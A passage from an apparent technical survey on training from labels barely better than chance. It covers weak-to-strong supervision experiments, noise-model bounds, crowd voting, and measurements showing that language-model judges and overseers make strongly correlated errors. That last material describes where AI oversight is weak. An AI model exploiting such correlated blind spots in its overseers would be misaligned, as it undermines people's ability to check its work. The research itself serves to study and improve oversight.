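If the true answers on the second group were reversed, the same labels would be 81 percent accurate instead of 51, and the student would reach 100 percent instead of 40. No statistical test on the labels alone can distinguish these two situations. Comparing the labels with a hundred correct answers almost certainly would, because 51 and 81 percent are easy to tell apart in a sample of that size. Finding out where the supervisor fails would require checking its labels in each group separately.

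Without correct answers, the student needs an assumption that rules out one of the two situations. The simplest such assumption is that η(x) is below one half everywhere. Zhu and colleagues show that with K classes and only one correct answer per input, the best classifier for noisy labels is also the best for clean ones if and only if, at every input and for every possible true class, the supervisor is more likely to give the correct label than any other label.

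The requirement is stricter when the same input can have different true labels. Suppose 60 percent of patients with the same test results have a disease, and a supervisor misses 40 percent of the sick patients but never mislabels a healthy one. Only 36 percent of these patients get the label "sick", so the student will predict "healthy", although "sick" is the better prediction. Zhu and colleagues prove that noise is harmless for every possible distribution of true labels only if it spreads errors evenly over the wrong classes at each input. The overall error rate may still vary between inputs. With two classes, positives and negatives with the same features must have the same error rate, and it must be below one half.

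*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses a weaker condition, motivated by cases like blurry X-rays, which are more likely to be mislabeled than clear ones. At every input, the error rates for the two possible true answers must add up to less than 1, which makes a label informative at each input rather than only on average. But this condition alone doesn't determine the answer. If 75 percent of the labels for an input are "yes", the true answer could be "yes", with an error rate of 25 percent. It could also be "no", with an error rate of 75 percent, as long as the supervisor would have mislabeled a true "yes" there less than 25 percent of the time.

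Other recent results assume errors have a simpler structure. *MIND* (2026), which studies labels produced by models, treats the noise at each input as a blend of a few basic error patterns. By its identifiability theorem, the labels determine each pattern within the part of the student's internal feature space where it applies, if correct labels dominate in that pattern. This can replace a different error rate for every input with a few unknown patterns. The theorem doesn't help with the narrow expert, because the expert's wrong labels dominate on 60 percent of inputs.

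*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) proves that the clean labels are the only solution to a particular training objective when the student trains on the full distribution of noisy labels, even if the noise differs between examples. The proof assumes, among other things, that the student can represent the true labeling exactly. No objective can recover the clean labels under every kind of noise, because different true labelings, each with its own noise, can produce the same noisy labels.

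Collecting several labels for each input can also help. *InstanT* (2023) repeats a proof by Liu and colleagues that two independent labels per input are not enough to determine the error rates, but three informative ones are. With two classes, the unknowns are the two error rates and the true probability of a positive. Two labels with the same error rates give only two independent measurements, which are how often a label is positive and how often both are. A third label adds how often all three are positive. This still requires both classes to occur at the input, or among inputs that share the same error rates. If the true answer is always "no", repeated labels only measure the share of wrong "yes" labels more precisely. The fixed-rule supervisor can't provide independent labels, because it always gives the same label to the same input.

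Zhu and colleagues tried to measure how often the majority label is wrong in CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten classes labeled by people. They used its noisiest version, "Worst", in which 40.21 percent of the labels are wrong. They trained one simple classifier on the clean labels and another on the noisy ones, then compared the class probabilities that the two predicted. They estimated that the most likely noisy label differs from the most likely clean label on at most 4 percent of images, which suggests that the majority label was rarely wrong despite the many mistakes. The estimate depends on clean labels and on how well the two classifiers capture the true probabilities. It is also a poor guide to a supervisor with 51 percent accuracy on yes-or-no questions, because the CIFAR-10N labels are much better than chance for a ten-class task. At 51 percent, a small drop in accuracy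 is enough to make the majority label wrong.

### Students that cannot copy the errors

The formula P(η(x) < 1/2) assumes a student that can learn a separate answer for every input. A more restricted student has to treat many inputs alike, which can keep it from learning its supervisor's errors.

Applying the linear relation for random flips at each input and then averaging over inputs gives

noisy error = average of η(x) + average of (1 − 2η(x)) × [1 if the rule is wrong at x, 0 if it is right].

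When η(x) is above one half, the factor 1 − 2η(x) is negative, so being wrong at x improves the fit to the supervisor's labels. An unrestricted student that fits these labels as well as possible is therefore wrong at every such x. A restricted student is limited to the rules it can represent, and a wrong rule may fit better than the true rule on some inputs and worse on others. The true rule fits better overall than a rival exactly when the supervisor is right more than half the time on the inputs where the rival is wrong. It can therefore fit best even if the supervisor is always wrong on many individual inputs.

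Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, written to ten decimal places, and the correct answer is "yes" above 0.5. The student can only choose a threshold and answer "yes" above it. The supervisor reverses the correct answer whenever the last two digits form a number below 49, so it is right 51 percent of the time. If the student puts its threshold at 0.6, it is wrong on every number between 0.5 and 0.6. The supervisor is right on 51 percent of those numbers, so a threshold of 0.5 would match more of its labels. This is true of any threshold that isn't extremely close to 0.5, so with enough labels the student settles near 0.5 and reaches almost 100 percent accuracy. A student that could use the last two digits would learn to copy the supervisor's errors as well and reach only 51 percent.

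Suppose instead that the supervisor reverses the answer for all numbers within 0.245 of the boundary. It is again right on 51 percent of inputs. But a threshold of 0.255 now matches 75.5 percent of the labels, compared with 51 percent for the true threshold, because it is wrong only between 0.255 and 0.5, where the supervisor is always wrong too. No threshold matches more, and the student ends up with a true accuracy of 75.5 percent. The restriction still helps, because the student can't reproduce the supervisor's errors on both sides of the boundary at once, but the student doesn't learn the true threshold.

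So a student can recover the truth from the second 51 percent supervisor, but only if the errors have no pattern that the student can represent and exploit. In the example with the last two digits, the student can't distinguish the errors from random errors with a noise rate of 0.49, and it needs as many labels as it would if they were random.

Restrictions can hurt if they prevent the student from representing the truth. Zhu and colleagues compared several students on CIFAR images. A large network with all its layers trained on the labels became less accurate as the noise increased. A linear classifier on the raw pixels lost little accuracy under noise but was never very accurate. They got both accuracy and robustness by giving the linear classifier features from a network that had learned to represent images without these labels. On the "Worst" labels, this student reached 95.71 percent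 accuracy, slightly below the 96.34 percent of the best competing method, and it beat all the listed competitors on the other five sets of human labels. The pretrained features made the truth easy to represent with a linear classifier, which had little capacity to fit individual labeling mistakes.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested this directly with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the internal features of a fixed model. They used a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family to extract features of the questions in SciQ, a dataset of science questions. The weak supervisors were probes that could use only the first k features. These probes learned from 10,000 correctly labeled examples and then labeled the other 13,000 for the student. The student could use all of the supervisor's features and more, so it could copy its supervisor perfectly.

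The student mostly copied the supervisor. Its accuracy was not substantially better than the supervisor's, and the two agreed much more often than the supervisor was right, so the student had learned many of the supervisor's mistakes. Agreement stayed below 100 percent, probably because the data were finite and training included a mild penalty on large weights.

Burns and colleagues then replaced these labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until the accuracy matched. The student now did substantially better than its labels. It had the same features as before, but none of them predicted which labels were wrong.

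A third experiment combined the two kinds of error. The supervisor used the first 300 features, and Burns and colleagues added various amounts of random noise to its labels. A student with all the features averaged out the random flips but reproduced the supervisor's own mistakes, so it recovered almost the accuracy that the supervisor had before the noise.

In their experiment with whole language models, where the PGR varied widely at equal error rates, one set of labels for each dataset came from a weak model. Burns and colleagues made the other five from the correct labels by flipping those of

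- random examples,
- the longest prompts,
- the shortest prompts,
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident,
- the examples on which it was most confidently correct.

The last set puts the errors where the strong model has the best grasp of the answer. Training also went differently with each set. With the weak model's labels, the student often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. When the labels on the longest prompts were flipped, it learned the errors much faster, because length is an easy pattern to learn. With random flips, it often kept improving throughout training, because it learned the signal but not the errors.

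This helps to explain why large students can beat small supervisors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even without early stopping. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones when finetuning data are limited, even though they are large enough to copy them. Stopping training before the student learns the errors can also help. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy was highest raised the PGR by 15 percentage points. But this requires correct labels, and choosing when to stop by agreement with the weak labels captured only about a third of the improvement.

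To see what happens when copying is easy, Burns and colleagues added a remark to every prompt saying whether the supervisor thought the statement was correct. The student could now match the labels by repeating the remark, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With a training method that rewards the student for confident answers, even when those contradict the supervisor, PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. Burns and colleagues worry that future models will be able to copy human supervisors in a similar way, because a model trained on large amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes.

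## Errors chosen by an adversary, and learning that is possible but too slow to compute

The students in the last section recovered the truth when they could not represent the pattern in their supervisor's errors. Learning theorists rarely know that pattern in advance, so they ask what they can guarantee about a student if an adversary chooses the errors. A guarantee that holds against the most harmful pattern an adversary could choose also holds against any pattern that arises by accident. The guarantee depends on what the adversary may change and how much time the student has to compute.

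### Massart noise

The mildest adversary chooses the error rate η(x) for each input but can't raise it above a bound η, which is below one half. Learning theorists call this Massart noise. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gives an equivalent description, in which each label is correct with probability 1 − η and the adversary picks it otherwise. Since the adversary may pick the correct label, some inputs can always be labeled correctly.

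The correct label is the more likely one at every input, so the labels determine the truth. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, work out how many labels a student needs if it picks the rule with the fewest disagreements from a class of VC dimension d. They write h for 1 − 2η, the smallest signal factor that any input can have. Once the number of labels n exceeds d/h², the student's expected noisy error is above the best possible by at most an amount of order d/(nh), up to a logarithmic factor. Each wrong answer adds at least h to the noisy error, so dividing by h again gives a bound on the true error. To reach a true error of ε, the student needs on the order of

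d/(ε(1 − 2η)²)

labels, again up to a logarithmic factor. This is the same order as for random flips, so an adversary of this kind does little harm to a student with unlimited computing time.

However, η is now the highest error rate on any input rather than the average. A supervisor with 51 percent accuracy has an average error rate of 0.49, so η can be 0.49 only if the error rate is the same on every input, which makes the errors random flips. If the error rate varies between inputs, η is closer to one half. For example, a supervisor that is right 50.1 percent of the time on 90 percent of inputs and 59.1 percent of the time on the rest still has 51 percent accuracy, but its η is 0.499, and the formula gives 250,000 d/ε labels instead of 2,500 d/ε.

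### What a fast algorithm can guarantee under Massart noise

The label count assumes that the student can search through every rule in the class. Most research on faster methods concerns halfspaces, rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary and answer "yes" on one side of it. Efficient algorithms for halfspaces with random flips date from the 1990s, but Massart noise was much harder. In 1988 Sloan asked for an efficient algorithm for an even simpler class, rules of the form "yes if any of these features is present". According to Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, nobody knew until their paper whether an efficient student could reach even 49 percent error with noise bounded at only 1 percent.

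Kearns's method of correcting statistics does not work under Massart noise. The method subtracts the expected effect of the noise, but under Massart noise that effect varies from input to input in a way the student doesn't know.

Diakonikolas and colleagues train a boundary with a loss that penalizes each label on the wrong side in proportion to its distance from the boundary and gives a smaller reward for each label on the right side. A parameter λ, close to η, sets the balance. The average loss at an input is then

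(the boundary's error rate on labels there − λ) × distance.

The true boundary has an error rate of at most η everywhere, so its loss is negative if λ is slightly above η. The boundary with the lowest loss must then also have a negative loss, which means its error rate is below λ on average when inputs farther from it count for more. It may still do badly on inputs close to it. The algorithm therefore keeps this boundary's answers only for inputs beyond a certain distance, sets those inputs aside and trains a new boundary on the rest. Repeating this produces a list of boundaries, each of which classifies its own region.

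This takes polynomial time for any distribution of inputs, and the student disagrees with at most a fraction η + ε of the noisy labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the student's true error may be as high as 2η + ε. That limit is useful at η = 0.01, where it is about 2 percent, but not at η = 0.49, where it is about 98 percent.

The uneven supervisor is right on 51 percent of inputs, so the true labels disagree with 49 percent of its labels, and a coin toss disagrees with 50 percent. The algorithm guarantees a student that disagrees with at most about 49.9 percent. Such a student could still be wrong on about 94 percent of inputs, including all those where the supervisor is right 50.1 percent of the time, because each mistake there raises the expected disagreement on that input by only 0.002. The same guarantee would be much stronger if the errors were random flips with η = 0.49,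 since a noisy error of 0.49 + ε would then imply a true error of at most 50ε.

A better algorithm probably can't improve the guarantee by much. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) studies statistical query algorithms, which use only statistics about the data and are the kind covered by Kearns's theorem. It proves that no efficient algorithm of this kind can guarantee a noisy error below some constant multiple of η, and that this limit approaches η as η approaches one half. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) proves that the limit is exactly η for every η up to one half, even if the adversary leaves nearly all labels correct and flips the rest with probability η. With η = 0.49, nearly every label could be correct, and an efficient student of this kind still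 couldn't guarantee matching more than 51 percent of them.

The proof hides the rule in one direction of a high-dimensional space. In every other direction, positive and negative examples follow the same bell curve. Along the hidden direction their distributions differ, but their averages, variances and many higher moments still almost match the bell curve's. A statistic therefore reveals almost nothing unless it is computed along the hidden direction, and there are far too many directions to try. The student can do no better than always give the more common answer, which disagrees with a share η of the labels. The hidden rule is a polynomial, which becomes a flat boundary once each product of features is treated as a separate feature.

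These results don't cover algorithms that do more than collect statistics, though very few known learning methods do more. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) covers all polynomial-time algorithms, with a limit that is a constant multiple of η. The proof assumes that Learning with Errors, a problem used as the basis for encryption schemes, is as hard as cryptographers widely believe.

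The student can avoid these limits if the inputs have a convenient distribution. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) lists several polynomial-time algorithms for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. But such algorithms are often polynomial-time only for a fixed noise rate. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos cite an algorithm for a broader family of distributions whose running time is d raised to a power that grows exponentially with a polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η). At η = 0.49, 1/(1 − 2η) is 50, which makes the algorithm far too slow to run.

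### Tsybakov noise

Massart noise rules out inputs on which the supervisor is only guessing. Tsybakov noise allows error rates arbitrarily close to one half, or even equal to it, as long as they are rare. In the version that Nasser and Tiegel use, the share of inputs with an error rate within t of one half must satisfy

P(η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t) ≤ A·t^(α/(1−α))

for every t between 0 and 1/2, where A and α are constants. A larger α means that near-guesses are rarer.

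Suppose the supervisor's edge is spread evenly between 0 and 0.02 across inputs, so its average edge is 0.01 and its accuracy is 51 percent. The share of inputs with an edge of at most t is 50t, which meets the condition with A = 50 and α = 1/2. A student with unlimited labels still learns the correct label for practically every input.

But removing the last mistakes takes many labels. A student that is wrong on the tenth of inputs with the smallest edges disagrees with the labels only 0.02 percentage points more often than the truth does. With random flips at η = 0.49, the difference would be 0.2 points. In general, a student that is wrong on the share e of inputs with the smallest edges has an excess noisy error of only 0.02e². For α = 1/2, Nasser and Tiegel quote a label count that grows as the excess noisy error to the power −3/2. The number of labels in this example therefore grows as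 1/e³, and halving the true error takes about eight times as many labels instead of twice as many.

Learning is harder when the student must also run fast. Nasser and Tiegel show that under Tsybakov noise, with constant A and α bounded away from 1, no efficient statistical query algorithm for halfspaces can guarantee an error on the noisy labels noticeably below one half if the inputs may have any distribution. They show the same when a tiny share of inputs get coin-toss labels and all other labels are correct. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) also lets the error rate reach one half but requires normally distributed inputs. This allows an algorithm whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

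### Malicious and nasty noise

A malicious adversary can replace an example's input as well as its label. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, analyses a model in which the student receives a genuine input with its correct label with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, the adversary supplies any input with any label. It has unlimited computing power and can see everything the student has computed so far.

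Kearns and Li proved that a student can guarantee a true error of ε only if η is below

ε/(1 + ε).

A learner can reach a true error of 5 percent only if the adversary controls less than 4.8 percent of the examples. In general, if the adversary controls a fraction η of the examples, the error target ε must be above η/(1 − η). Near chance, at η = 0.49, this bound is 0.49/0.51, or 96 percent.

To see why, suppose two rules give different answers on only one input, which makes up a share ε of the population. Genuine examples of this input arrive with frequency (1 − η)ε. The adversary uses all its replacements on this input, so it also arrives with the opposite label at frequency η. When the two frequencies are equal, the student receives as many "yes" labels as "no" labels for this input, whichever rule is true. Solving η = (1 − η)ε for ε gives the limit, η/(1 − η). At η = 0.49 the disputed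 input makes up 96 percent of the population, so a student that picks the wrong answer for it is wrong 96 percent of the time.

A student that instead tosses a coin each time the disputed input appears is wrong on 48 percent of the population under either rule. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) proves that ½·η/(1 − η) is the optimal error under malicious noise for students that may randomize their answers, so the 96 percent limit applies only to students that give a fixed answer to each input. But tossing a coin for every input gives an error of 50 percent without any labels, so in the worst case unlimited labels reduce the error by only 2 points.

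This attack requires the adversary to choose the inputs as well as the labels. If it could change only the labels, again with probability η per example, it would produce Massart noise, and a student with enough labels and computing time could learn the truth at η = 0.49.

Even when η is below the limit, learning takes many more examples as η approaches it. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* writes Δ for the remaining distance and shows that any student needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements can take dε/Δ². Suppose the target error is 10 percent, the adversary controls 9 percent of the examples, and d is 100. Ignoring constant factors, the lower bound is about 230,000 examples, while the fewest-disagreements method needs about 12 million. The paper gives a better algorithm that comes close to the lower bound for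 one family of classes.

A nasty adversary sees the whole clean dataset before it decides which examples to corrupt, while a malicious one can corrupt only examples picked at random. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* shows that this difference hardly matters if the student has to cope with any distribution of inputs. Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise can also be learned efficiently under nasty noise at the same noise rate, with almost the same accuracy.

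If the distribution is fixed in advance, the difference can be arbitrarily large. For any factor r, the paper constructs a class that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy at some malicious noise rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51 percent accuracy at a nasty noise rate of η/r. This assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Boosting in the Presence of Noise* (2005) shows under the same assumption that efficient methods for combining weak rules can't generally get their error below the noise rate if they treat the procedure that finds those rules as a black box.

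The gap exists partly because malicious noise can leave evidence. If the same input appears with both labels, the adversary must have supplied at least one of them, and an algorithm can use this. The paper proves that if an algorithm that ignores such contradictory pairs can tolerate malicious noise at rate η, then an efficient student can tolerate nasty noise at a rate just under η/2.

Blanc's results for nasty noise also show that a student can learn little from a supervisor near chance. The optimal error for a randomizing student is 3η/2 when the distribution is arbitrary, which is no better than a coin toss once η reaches 1/3. For a fixed distribution it is η, so at η = 0.49 the student does only one percentage point better than guessing.

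### A few verified labels

In the case with the disputed input, a single verified example would probably be enough. If it comes from the genuine population, it has a 96 percent chance of being the disputed input, and its label then shows which rule is true.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) develops this idea for datasets in which only a share α of the points are genuine and the others are arbitrary. When α is one half or less, the adversary can build a complete alternative dataset that looks as genuine as the real one. With α = 0.2 it could build four, and the student could not tell which of the five was real. The paper therefore studies list-decodable learning, in which the student returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. In a related setting, semi-verified learning, the student also gets a small number of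 points guaranteed to be genuine.

The student can combine the two settings by using the large, mostly corrupted dataset to produce the list and the verified points to choose from it. The choice requires few verified points. Suppose the list contains 100 rules, one of which has a true error of 5 percent, and the student wants to avoid any rule with an error of 45 percent or more. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 115 verified labels are enough for 99 percent confidence. This number grows only with the logarithm of the list's length and does not depend on how many features the rules use.

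Verified labels can't improve a list that contains no good answer. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only rough lists, so the answer chosen from them was rough too. It studies how to make the lists more accurate when estimating an average. There can be far fewer verified points than dimensions, but the best way to combine them with the untrusted data is still unknown.

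### When random errors make a solvable problem infeasible

Computing time can be the obstacle even if all errors are random flips. For halfspaces the cost is moderate: the growth in labels from 1/ε to 1/ε² already described. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, scale all inputs to length 1 and assume that none lies within a distance m of the true boundary. Converted from noisy error to a true error of e, and without logarithmic factors, the number of labels grows as follows:

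- 1/((1 − 2η)²m²e) with unlimited computing time,
- 1/((1 − 2η)²m²e²) for their efficient algorithm.

With η = 0.49, m = 0.1 and e = 0.05, these are 5 million and 100 million. The second is 20 times the first whatever the noise rate. The proof that efficient statistical query algorithms can't avoid such a gap applies when η = 1/3 and e is small enough. It doesn't cover noise rates near one half.

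The gap is much larger for parity functions, the exception to Kearns's method. Suppose each input has 100 yes-or-no features, and the answer is "yes" if an odd number of the features in some hidden subset are present. With correct labels, the student can find the subset by adding examples. The sum of two examples contains the features on which they differ, and its answer is "yes" if exactly one of the two answers is "yes". By combining examples until only one feature remains, the student learns whether that feature belongs to the subset. This is Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, and it needs little more than 100 examples.

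Noise ruins the method because every addition combines the errors too. If two labels are each right with probability 0.51, their sum is right when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002.

The signal factor has fallen from 0.02 to 0.0004. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003) prove the general rule that the sum of k labels is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^k, so its signal factor is the original raised to the power k. The table shows how many such sums it takes to match one clean label at η = 0.49, measured in effective clean labels.

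| Labels added | Signal factor | Sums worth one clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 6.25 million |
| 4 | 0.00000016 | 39 trillion |
| 8 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

Gaussian elimination may have to add up to 100 labels.

Yet the noisy labels contain plenty of information. If all inputs are equally likely, any two parity functions differ on exactly half of them, so every wrong rule has a true error of 50 percent. For 2^100 rules and δ = 0.01, the bound from the variance argument is about 740,000 labels. With that many, the true rule almost certainly disagrees with the fewest labels. But a student that checked a billion rules per second would take about 40 trillion years to try them all. Statistics don't narrow the search, because rules that agree on exactly half the inputs are uncorrelated, so ruling out one gives no information about the others.

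Blum and colleagues found a faster method that sums fewer labels together but needs many more examples. They divide the features into blocks and look for pairs of examples that match throughout a block. Adding such a pair cancels every feature in that block. With k blocks, k − 1 rounds leave sums of 2^(k−1) examples, far fewer than Gaussian elimination uses. For n features and a fixed noise rate, the running time and the number of labels both grow as 2^(O(n/log n)), slightly more slowly than the 2^n of a full search.

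Near chance, most of this advantage disappears. Each added block makes matches easier to find, but it also doubles the number of labels in each sum, which squares the signal factor. With 100 features and η = 0.49 (51 percent accuracy), the best choice is only two blocks of 50. By a rough calculation, the student then needs on the order of 10²² labels to tell whether one feature belongs to the subset. At 75 percent accuracy, four blocks would reduce this to about 10¹³.

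With a little over 100 verified labels, the student could find the hidden subset almost instantly by Gaussian elimination, without using any of the 740,000 noisy labels.

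## Combining many labellers who are each slightly better than chance

Verified labels would solve the parity problem almost at once, but a developer may be unable to get them. It is often easier to find more labellers, such as people, models or hand-written rules. Even if each one is right only slightly more than half the time, their combined answers may be accurate enough to train a student.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

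The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this idea in 1785. In his jury theorem, a group votes on a yes-or-no question, and each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. As the group grows, the accuracy of the majority vote approaches 100 percent if p is above one half and zero if p is below one half.

At 51 percent the improvement is slow. The majority of three such voters is right with probability 0.51³ + 3 × 0.51² × 0.49, or 51.5 percent. For larger groups, the share of correct votes roughly follows a bell curve with mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of voters. The majority is right 95 percent of the time when the mean lies 1.645 standard deviations above one half, which gives

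n ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p)/(p − 1/2)².

That is about 65 votes per item at 60 percent accuracy, 270 at 55 percent and 6,800 at 51 percent. The number of votes scales with the inverse square of the edge, as it did for random flips, but each vote helps less. A student that chooses among a limited set of rules can use the labels on all items together, while a jury has to decide each item separately. At 51 percent accuracy, a jury would need 6.8 million votes to label a thousand items.

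### How correlation limits a crowd

The theorem assumes that voters err independently. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two labellers, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. If every pair in a group of k labellers has correlation ρ, the variance of the share of correct votes is

(p(1 − p)/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

A group of independent voters with the same variance would have

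k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

members. With ρ = 0.01, a hundred labellers are worth 50 independent ones and a thousand are worth 91. However large k becomes, the value never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 100 in this case. A hundred independent voters with 51 percent accuracy reach about 58 percent, so an unlimited crowd with this small correlation does no better.

With p = 0.51 and ρ = 0.01, the share of the whole crowd that labels an item correctly averages 51 percent and varies between items with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If this share follows a bell curve, it is above one half on 58 percent of items. More votes give a more precise estimate of each item's share but do not change it, so the accuracy of a majority vote levels off at about 58 percent.

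The 58 percent figure depends on the bell curve. Suppose that on 97 percent of items, 50.1 percent of the crowd is right, and on the rest, 79 percent of the crowd is right. The average accuracy and the correlation are practically the same as before, but the majority of an unlimited crowd is now right on every item. If instead 49.9 percent of the crowd is right on 95 percent of items and 74 percent of the crowd is right on the rest, the majority is right on only 5 percent of items. As with a single supervisor whose error rate varies, the result depends on how often η(x), now the share of the crowd that gets item x wrong, is below one half.

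### Correlated errors in language models

Language models are a cheap source of extra labels, but their errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent voters.

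The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same error patterns, allowing for differences in item difficulty, and they reached about 94 percent. The nine real models were all wrong on 51 items, while the expected number for independent judges is fewer than one. Choosing models from different developers did not help much, since each of the three most correlated pairs joined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

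The table applies the bell-curve approximation to unlimited crowds. The last column uses Kohli's average correlation.

| Accuracy of each labeller | Independent votes for 95% | Unlimited crowd, ρ = 0.01 | Unlimited crowd, ρ = 0.1 | Unlimited crowd, ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65 | 98% | 74% | 63% |
| 55% | 270 | 84% | 62% | 56% |
| 51% | 6,800 | 58% | 53% | 51% |

Other measurements find strong dependence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random choice among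 the wrong answers would give 33 percent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. It is based on how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. For example, two independent models with 90 percent accuracy on yes-or-no questions agree 82 percent of the time. If two real models with that accuracy agree 91 percent of the time, which is halfway from 82 to 100, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. Similarity rose with capability even though Goel and colleagues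 compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

Most of these models are much better than chance, and labellers near 51 percent accuracy may have less correlated errors. But a crowd of such labellers could reach 95 percent accuracy only if the correlation were below 1/6,800, or about 0.00015. Kohli's average correlation is more than 2,000 times higher.

### Finding the reliable labellers

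A majority vote gives every labeller the same influence. If the labellers err independently and their accuracies are known, the best rule gives each vote a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the labeller's accuracy. The weight is 2.2 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.04 at 51 percent, so one labeller at 90 percent counts as much as about 55 labellers at 51 percent.

Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the accuracies without correct answers in 1979, for patients whom several clinicians had classified. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe the method, which starts from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

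1. Treat the current answers as correct and estimate each labeller's error rates from them.
2. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is.

Suppose the first step estimates that one labeller is 90 percent accurate and two others are each 60 percent accurate. If the accurate labeller answers "yes" to an item and the others answer "no", the majority answer is "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the accurate labeller's answer makes the odds of "yes" 9 to 1, and each "no" divides those odds by 1.5, leaving 4 to 1. The second step therefore gives "yes" a probability of 80 percent. The next round uses these probabilities to estimate the error rates again.

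The method works because how often labellers agree depends on how accurate they are. Let s = 2p − 1 be the signal factor of a labeller with accuracy p. If two labellers err independently, they agree with probability (1 + s₁s₂)/2. Three labellers with accuracies of 90, 70 and 60 percent have signal factors of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and their pairs agree on 66, 58 and 54 percent of items. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the products of the signal factors, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the two products that involve the first labeller and dividing by the third gives 0.32 × 0.16/0.08 = 0.64, the square of that labeller's signal factor.

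But the square root of 0.64 could be 0.8 or −0.8. As with a single noisy supervisor, the labels look the same if every true answer is reversed and every accuracy p becomes 1 − p. Karger and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the average accuracy is above one half.

Agreement is also very hard to measure when labellers' accuracy is near chance. Two independent labellers with 51 percent accuracy agree on 50.02 percent of items. They would have to label about 25 million of the same items before the excess of 0.02 percentage points over chance reached two standard deviations.

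Correlated errors create a different problem because the method assumes that labellers err independently once the true answer is fixed. It can therefore overestimate the accuracy of labellers who share the same errors. On Kohli's main dataset, the method reached 70.7 percent, below the 72.0 percent from a simple majority vote. Weighting the judges by their accuracies, measured against the correct answers, gave only 72.2 percent.

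### How many votes each item needs

Karger and colleagues work out how many votes per item are necessary when labellers differ in accuracy but make independent errors. Each labeller has an accuracy p drawn at random from some distribution, and the quality of the crowd is

q = the average of (2p − 1)².

To get the error rate on items down to ε, the number of votes per item must be of the order of

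(1/q) ln(1/ε).

They give an algorithm that achieves this and prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. This holds even for algorithms that use earlier answers to choose the next labeller's items, as long as labellers never return. A system that could identify good labellers and give them more work might do better.

Two crowds with 51 percent average accuracy can have very different values of q. If everyone is right 51 percent of the time, q is 0.02² = 0.0004 and 1/q is 2,500. If 2 percent of the labellers are always right and the rest guess at random, q is 0.02 and 1/q is 50. Majority voting needs about 6,800 votes per item to reach 95 percent accuracy in either crowd, because a vote from a random labeller is right 51 percent of the time in both. Someone who knew which labellers in the mixed crowd were the experts would need 114. With that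 many votes, there is a 10 percent chance that no expert labelled a given item, and a guess is right in half of those cases.

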